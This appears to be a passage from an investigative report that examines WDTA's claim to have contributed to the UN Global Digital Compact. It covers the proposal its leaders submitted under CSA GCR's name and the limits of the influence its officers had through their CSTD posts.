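The Global Digital Compact is an agreement on digital technology and AI that UN member states adopted at the Summit of the Future. WDTA called itself "a contributor" to the compact in its July 2025 release. That could be true even if its role was small, because the UN invited governments, companies, NGOs and individuals to send in written proposals. The main call for proposals closed at the end of April 2023, the month in which WDTA says it was founded, but more consultations followed in 2024.

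The UN's website carries a proposal that WDTA's leaders wrote for CSA GCR, but the proposal doesn't mention WDTA. Yuhang Li and Mudi Xu are on the editorial board. They and their colleagues asked for a single set of global digital security standards and a UN-led system for transferring data across borders. They also offered governments CSA GCR's security framework as "a reliable reference". They thanked Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, for his support and guidance, along with China's internet regulator and two Chinese ministries.

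People who run WDTA contributed to the consultation under another organisation's name. WDTA may also have sent its own proposal or joined the later consultations, and either would make its claim literally true. But member states negotiated the final text, so neither would have given WDTA a say in it.

### What WDTA can fairly claim

WDTA was only about two years old in mid-2025, but it had unusually good access to the UN, better than that of many NGOs with consultative status. One of its officers had chaired CSTD while another was vice-chair. UNCTAD had listed a WDTA event at the Palais des Nations, a UN under-secretary-general had spoken at another, and, by WDTA's account, a UN institute had co-hosted a third.

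These links do not let WDTA speak for the UN or give its standards or certificates any UN authority. Kah and Major sat on the commission for Gambia and Hungary. As officers they could chair meetings and make introductions, but they could not commit other member states to anything. Such posts belong to the person, not to an NGO that the person helps to lead. World Science Forum's *Mr Peter Major* (2019) describes Major as the commission's vice-chair four years before WDTA's founding date.

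WDTA lost that tie when Major died. His death was announced on 15 September 2025 on a mailing list about the WSIS+20 review. In a reply, Marilia (2025) credited him with rescuing an earlier CSTD working group, on the Internet Governance Forum, and so opening the way for other working groups that brought governments and outside groups together. Major had spoken at WDTA's UN events in May 2024, September 2024 and July 2025. Kah is the only other WDTA officer known to have held office at CSTD.
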